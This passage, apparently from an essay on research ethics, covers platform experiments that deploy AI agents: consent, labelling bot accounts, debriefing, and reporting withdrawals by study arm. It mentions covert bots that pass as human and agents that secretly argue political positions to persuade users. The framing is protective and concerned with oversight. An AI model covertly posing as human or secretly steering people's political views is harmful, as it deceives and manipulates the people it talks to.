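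Companies face fewer formal limits. *Ethical considerations when companies study and fail to study their customers* notes that tests for quality improvement can fall outside the definition of research, so they may never reach an ethics committee. Users may expect more. In the letter *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub reports that nearly 40 per cent of users value transparency above any other feature of a social media experiment, including its purpose. A platform could reasonably run a holdout or a neutral agent under its ordinary terms but ask for explicit consent before assigning anyone to an agent that secretly argues for a political position.

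Labelling each AI account solves part of the problem but changes what the experiment measures. On Reddit, people replied less often to Oda and colleagues' declared bot than to their account that appeared human. However, labels don't always remove influence. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* found an effect even when the bot was openly an AI. If the deployed agent will carry a label, researchers should test it with one. To learn about covert agents, they can randomise the label among people who have agreed in advance that some accounts may be unlabelled bots.

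Researchers can tell participants the full details afterwards. *Empirically Studying Research Ethics with Interface* discusses a proposal to make this debriefing standard in field experiments, partly to hold researchers accountable. Participants should then be able to withdraw their data. If more people withdraw from the persuasive arm than from the others, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable, so researchers should report withdrawals by arm.
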